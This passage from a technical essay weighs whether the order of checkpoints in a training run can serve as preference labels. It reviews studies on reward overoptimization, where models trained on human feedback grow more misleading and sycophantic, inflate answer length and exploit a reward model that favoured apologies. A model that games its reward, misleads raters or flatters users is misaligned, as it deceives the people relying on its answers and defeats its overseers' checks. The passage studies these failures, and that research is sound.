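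Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, and without human raters. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment still shows what can happen when the reward cannot detect mistakes, a realistic problem for tasks that are hard to check. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. After training on human feedback, more than 80 percent of a model's answers received the top rating, well above the share before. All four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked, including unverified claims, also became more common.

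### Forgetting

A training run that improves a model overall can still make it worse at particular tasks. DITTO's models, for example, learned to write like their users but sometimes refused to write programs. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared published reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and counted the questions that only the earlier version answered correctly. One of the reasoning models, SmallThinker-3B, had improved in mathematics but not in science. The last column below gives the accuracy that chronological labels would have on questions where exactly one version was right.

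| Test | Correct before | Correct after | Correct only before | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 29.8% | 38.2% | 6.2% | 70% |
| Other competition mathematics | 65.0% | 69.2% | 9.8% | 59% |
| Graduate-level science | 32.8% | 28.3% | 21.7% | 44% |

The drop in science performance is small enough to be due to chance. But even if there was no real change, labels that are useful for Olympiad problems would be useless for science questions from the same run. A developer should check whether performance improved on each kind of task, and use chronological labels only where it did.

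Li, Xu and colleagues also trained models and saved eight checkpoints per run. On 6.4 to 56.1 percent of questions, depending on the model and test, the last checkpoint was wrong but an earlier one had been right. The highest figures are misleading because they come from multiple-choice science questions, which a model can get right by guessing. A model that guessed among four options at every checkpoint would be right at least once on 90 percent of questions and right at the end on 25 percent, so it would appear to have forgotten 65 percent. On competition mathematics, where guessing rarely works, the figures were between 6.4 and 29.8 percent.

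### Why the errors recur across a run

All checkpoints in a run train on the same reward, so a flaw in that reward tends to push them all in the same direction. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. If a policy trained against it apologizes more at each checkpoint, chronological labeling will keep marking the more apologetic answer as better. Sampling more answers from the same checkpoints only repeats this systematic error.

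Checkpoints from one run can be weak on the same questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions would make the released 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 give in to a user. They first accounted for how often an earlier model changed its answers without pressure. They then added data on which questions made Tülu 3's checkpoint after preference training give in, and this removed 85 percent of the remaining prediction error. The same data from a model trained separately from the same pretrained base removed only 19 percent.

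### Stopping before the peak

If output quality rises and then falls during a run, a developer could discard the checkpoints after the peak. They would still need to find the peak even if training penalized drift from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the initial policy.

The measured reward keeps rising after output quality peaks, so it cannot be used to locate the peak. To find it, Yang, Guo and colleagues needed a judge that cost about 20 times as much as the one used in training. Grading a few checkpoints with such a judge may still be affordable, since it takes far fewer judgments than labeling every pair.

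A training run may also have no peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that optimizing an imperfect reward can produce steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery.

Even when the peak is known, the last checkpoints before it are hard to order. On the curve from Gao and colleagues, a checkpoint at 80 percent of the distance to the peak already has 98 percent of the peak reward, so the result of most comparisons between their outputs would depend on chance. Stopping at the peak also does not remove trends in traits such as length, which may have been growing since the first step.

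Changing the reward during training can help too. Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly left out some checklist items at each step, so the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. On science questions, leaving out about half the items reduced the decline after the peak from 21.5 to 16.4 points. This made the final model better, but chronological labels after the peak would still mostly be wrong.

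Replacing the reward model with one trained on fresh human judgments could delay the peak. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would move the peak k times as far away, assuming that distances add up across rounds and that α and β stay the same. But this requires the human labels that a chronological ordering is supposed to avoid.

### Using only early checkpoints

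The more cautious approach of keeping only the first part of every run, where improvement is usually fastest, would have failed for the legal model in *Better Call Reward*. During its 476-step training run, the model's score on a separate test of 84 questions fell from 42 correct at step 15 to 37 at step 30 and 28 at step 45, while the measured reward rose. The sample is small, but the direction matches the much larger loss by the end of the run.

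Early checkpoints also limit what a reward model can learn. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to the growing difference between the outputs a reward model was trained on and those the policy later produces. Training a reward model only on early answers leaves out the jargon-filled answers of an overoptimized policy, so it gives no basis for scoring them low. T-REX had a related limitation with HalfCheetah, where it learned from the earliest recordings to crawl faster rather than walk upright.

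### Mixing runs with different objectives

Errors that recur within a run may cancel if other runs push the same trait in the opposite direction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 40 reinforcement learning runs whose rewards either emphasized or suppressed a value, such as mentorship. After 1,000 steps, 19 of the 20 models trained to emphasize a value were more sycophantic than a neutral baseline, and all 20 trained to suppress one were less so. Most of the individual differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Chronological labels from a balanced mixture of these runs would favor sycophancy much less consistently than labels from only the runs that emphasized a value.

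Mixing runs works less well for length, which rose in all three settings that Singhal and colleagues studied, even when they tried to limit it. To offset this, the developer would have to include runs that improve quality while keeping answers short. Both outputs in each pair should still come from the same run, since step 500 of one run is not necessarily better than step 300 of another.

### Checking the order with people

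Human judges can detect a decline that the measured reward doesn't show if they compare the right checkpoints. On the overoptimization curve, comparing the middle of a run with its end reveals the decline much earlier than comparing the start with the end. The end becomes worse than the middle once the run passes about 1.36 times the peak distance, when only about 13 percent of checkpoint pairs are in the wrong order. By the time the end becomes worse than the start, 68 percent are. A developer should make both comparisons, because most of the decline may happen early in a run like the legal model's.

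The raters also need enough time and information to detect mistakes. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have approved many of the wrong labels, because they accepted more incorrect answers as training went on. For tasks with known answers, checking the outputs against those answers avoids this problem. For other tasks, a few careful judgments by people who can consult the sources are more useful than many quick ones.

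If the check shows that later outputs are worse, the developer could reverse the labels instead of discarding the pairs. Reversed labels would have been right on 97 percent of the questions that separated the two versions of the legal model. But a reward model trained on them might learn only to penalize citations and long answers, which would be just as harmful when a question needs them. Reversal is therefore safest on pairs whose answers are similar in length and style, which may be rare after a run that changed both.
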